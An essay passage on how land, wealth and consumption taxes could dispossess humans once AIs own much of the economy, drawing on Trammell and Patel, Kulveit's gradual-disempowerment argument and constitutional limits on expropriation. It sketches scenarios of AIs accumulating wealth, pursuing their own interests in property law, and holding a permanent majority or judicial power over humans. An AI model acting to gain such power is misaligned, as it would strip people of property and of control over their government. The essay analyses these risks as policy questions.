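A land tax can force people out of their homes even if it applies equally to humans and AIs. Suppose a plot would rent for $10,000 a year and buyers want a return of 5 percent, so it sells for $200,000. If the government introduces a tax of $9,000 a year, the plot earns its owner $1,000 a year and sells for $20,000. An AI with a profitable factory on such a plot can pay the tax from its income, but a person who only lives there has to find $9,000 a year elsewhere or sell for a tenth of the old price.

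A government might tax land heavily for good reasons. Trammell and Patel favour taxing land and other natural resources more heavily than machines, because landlords can't move their land abroad. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, and the faster they multiply, the faster a high-tax country loses them. If capital earns 5 percent a year, an investor who puts all new money into whichever of two countries has lower taxes would take about a decade to double their holdings there. At 100 percent, it would take no more than a year. Governments that compete for robots may therefore rely increasingly on taxing land, which is a large part of what ordinary people own.

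Some economists prefer a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back in equal amounts, because it does little to discourage saving. But an AI that reinvests everything consumes nothing in the usual sense. Mowshowitz warns that such taxes would speed up the loss of human power by letting AIs' wealth grow untaxed.

The effect of these taxes depends on who receives the money. If the government divided a land tax equally among humans, it could support people who own no land. If it spent the money on data centres, the tax would make human landowners poorer and give humans nothing in return. Humans would therefore need some control over the government as well as secure title deeds.

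### Laws that no longer need human support

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control gradually, without a sudden leap in AI abilities or any openly hostile AI. The usual incentives of companies and governments would lead them to rely on humans less. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a possible outcome in which people are out of work and cannot afford what they need to survive.

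In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit argued that the vote might not protect people. Elections are only one source of human control over the state. Humans also do the state's thinking, serve as its soldiers and police, and can revolt. He expects all of these to weaken at about the same time as human labour loses its value. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that a society that doesn't need people's work has less incentive to care about them.

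Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that people can have power because they are able to destroy things, not only because they are needed to produce them, and that a society could deliberately keep that destructive power widely shared. They compare this to going to the gym now that most jobs no longer keep people fit. Kulveit replies that biological weapons endanger humans much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. He thinks that if the threat did work, it would give the state a reason to want fewer humans moving around freely.

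Kulveit seems right about the distant future, but Trammell and Patel have a good point about the years before it. While democracy lasts, automation should make redistribution easier, because governments will no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings as an incentive to work hard. Voters might have a long time to redistribute wealth if AI progress slows. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress.

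If Assadi's argument is right, humans have some protection against hostile tax laws, since an AI that expects to become obsolete has a reason to oppose taxes that ruin idle owners. But the fear of being next protects owners best when everyone can recognise a robbery, and a tax that rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year may never cause much alarm. If wealth grows by 3 percent a year and a wealth tax takes 4 percent, owners with no other income lose about 1 percent a year even if they spend nothing. After a century they have 37 percent left, while an AI with a job could replace the loss from its wages.

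Humans might also use the law against AIs first. A reader of *Beyond Control: The Strategic Case for AI Rights* asked whether human lawmakers would be tempted to confiscate AIs' wealth once there was a lot of it. AIs would then have a reason to want strong constitutional protection for all property while humans still wrote the laws. The same protection might help humans later, if it covered every owner.

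### Where taxation becomes expropriation

The United States Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. But American courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, so a legislature that wanted to take a group's wealth would have a reason to do it through taxes.

People disagree about when a tax becomes expropriation. Trammell and Patel want a high tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, because they see almost no other way to limit inequality after full automation. Mowshowitz calls taxing wealth aggressively the "nice" way of not respecting private property. Germany's Constitutional Court suggested in 1995 that a wealth tax, together with other taxes, should leave owners about half of the income from their property, but in 2006 it decided that the constitution set no such general limit.

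Whether a tax is expropriation depends partly on what counts as full compensation for the owner. A homeowner who pays $2,000 a year for police and courts gets something valuable in return. If the tax instead takes almost all of the land's rental value and the government spends it on AIs' data centres, the homeowner has lost nearly everything the land was worth, even though AIs pay the same rate and the homeowner still legally owns it.

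Constitutional limits can also change. India removed property from its list of fundamental rights in 1978. Assadi imagines 49 states amending the US Constitution against Alaska, but 38 would be enough once two-thirds of both houses of Congress had proposed the amendment. Supermajority requirements like these can stop a temporary majority from seizing property in a panic. They would be much less useful against AIs that had a permanent majority, or that served as the judges who decide what the constitution means.
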